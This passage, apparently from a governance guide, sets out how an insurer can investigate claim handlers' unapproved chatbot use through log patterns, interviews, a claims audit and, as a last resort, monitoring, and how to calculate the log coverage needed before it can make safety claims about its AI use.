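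| A few handlers account for most missing sessions | Habit, lack of training or trouble with access | Offer help before assuming misconduct |
| Many drafts are opened and discarded | The drafts are poor, or handlers are catching mistakes | Review a sample of the drafts |
| Most drafts reach the claim file | The use may be real but save no time | Measure how long handlers spend checking drafts |

The last result is easy to overlook. If a draft saves ten minutes of typing but takes ten minutes to check, handlers could use the tool as intended and finish no sooner. The problem would then be the tool's value, and the insurer would waste time by searching further for workarounds.

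Next, someone other than the handlers' manager should talk to about ten of them, chosen to cover the patterns in the data. Ten people can't show how common a problem is, but they can explain a gap that the insurer might otherwise spend weeks analysing. If several say they use a chatbot for disputed fire claims, the insurer knows what to look for.

A random audit of 200 finished claims comes after that because it takes about 50 hours of handlers' time. It is the first check in this sequence that can estimate how much work handlers do with outside tools. If it finds that handlers used outside tools on about 50 claims, the insurer should ask what those tools do better and whether it can approve one. If it finds almost no such use but network traffic to chatbots is heavy, handlers may be hiding their use or using chatbots for something else.

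Network and device monitoring of named people should come last, and only if the earlier checks leave a question that justifies the intrusion. If the insurer learns that medical records are going to a public chatbot, however, it should stop the transfers before investigating why they happened.

### When to stop relying on the log

As soon as the insurer finds outside use that it can't measure, it should stop using the log to make claims about the safety of all its AI use. It can resume making those claims when the work missing from the log is too small, or known to be safe enough, to change the conclusion.

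Suppose it will tolerate wrong decisions on 2% of AI-assisted claims. The approved tool's error rate is 1%, and a review of outside-tool claims suggests that their error rate is no higher than 6%. The log coverage it needs is:

- **Minimum coverage** = (outside limit − tolerated rate) ÷ (outside limit − approved tool's rate) = (6% − 2%) ÷ (6% − 1%) = 80%

The insurer's coverage is 67%, so it can't yet say that its AI use meets the 2% standard. About 150 of the 200 audited claims would involve AI, and with the margin of error for a sample that size, the audit would have to show coverage of about 86% before the insurer could be reasonably confident that the true figure was above 80%. If the outside tools' error rate could be as high as 10%, the minimum true coverage would rise from 80% to 89%.

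Until then, the insurer can base its overall safety figure on a random sample of finished claims, whichever tool the handlers used. It can still publish a corrected error rate for the approved tool alone, but that rate is not evidence about the kinds of claim that handlers take elsewhere.
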